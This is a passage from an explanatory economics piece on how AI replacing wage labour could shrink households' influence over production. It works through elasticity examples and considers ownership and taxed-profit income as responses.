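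Agents could also give consumers more control. They could find the few hundred people in a region who want an unusual product and combine their orders so that a firm could cover its fixed costs.

Kulveit and colleagues are more concerned about who has money to spend. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of American GDP, and about 60% of GDP goes to labour. Consumers can influence production mainly because they earn wages. If AI systems did most of the work, households could lose much of that income, and the economy might increasingly serve AI operations, such as building vast computing infrastructure. GDP could keep growing while this happened.

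Under the demand formula, households would lose influence over output if their share of purchases fell. Suppose households come to want 10% more of a product, the elasticity of supply is 2, and the elasticity of all buyers' demand is 1. Output rises by 4.7% if households make 70% of purchases, but by only 1.3% if they make 20%.

Households may also have to compete with firms for scarce resources, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to include land, energy and raw materials. Suppose households use 80% of a region's electricity and AI firms use the rest, and the firms then want 50% more at every price. If the elasticity of supply is 0.25 and the elasticity of demand is 1, the price rises by about 8% and total output by only 2%. Households use about 7% less electricity, although they want as much as before at any given price.

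Sales between firms can still depend on what consumers want. A data centre that runs a service for households depends on household demand, just as a steelworks depends on people who buy cars. The concern is firms that keep reinvesting their income in activities that no person wants. If people own those firms, they can demand the profits and spend them, but influence over production would then depend on share ownership, which is more concentrated than wages.

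Governments could instead tax the profits and give everyone an income, which Kulveit and colleagues mention as one way people might continue to benefit. Households could then still shape production through what they buy, but only while they had enough influence over policy to keep the payments coming.
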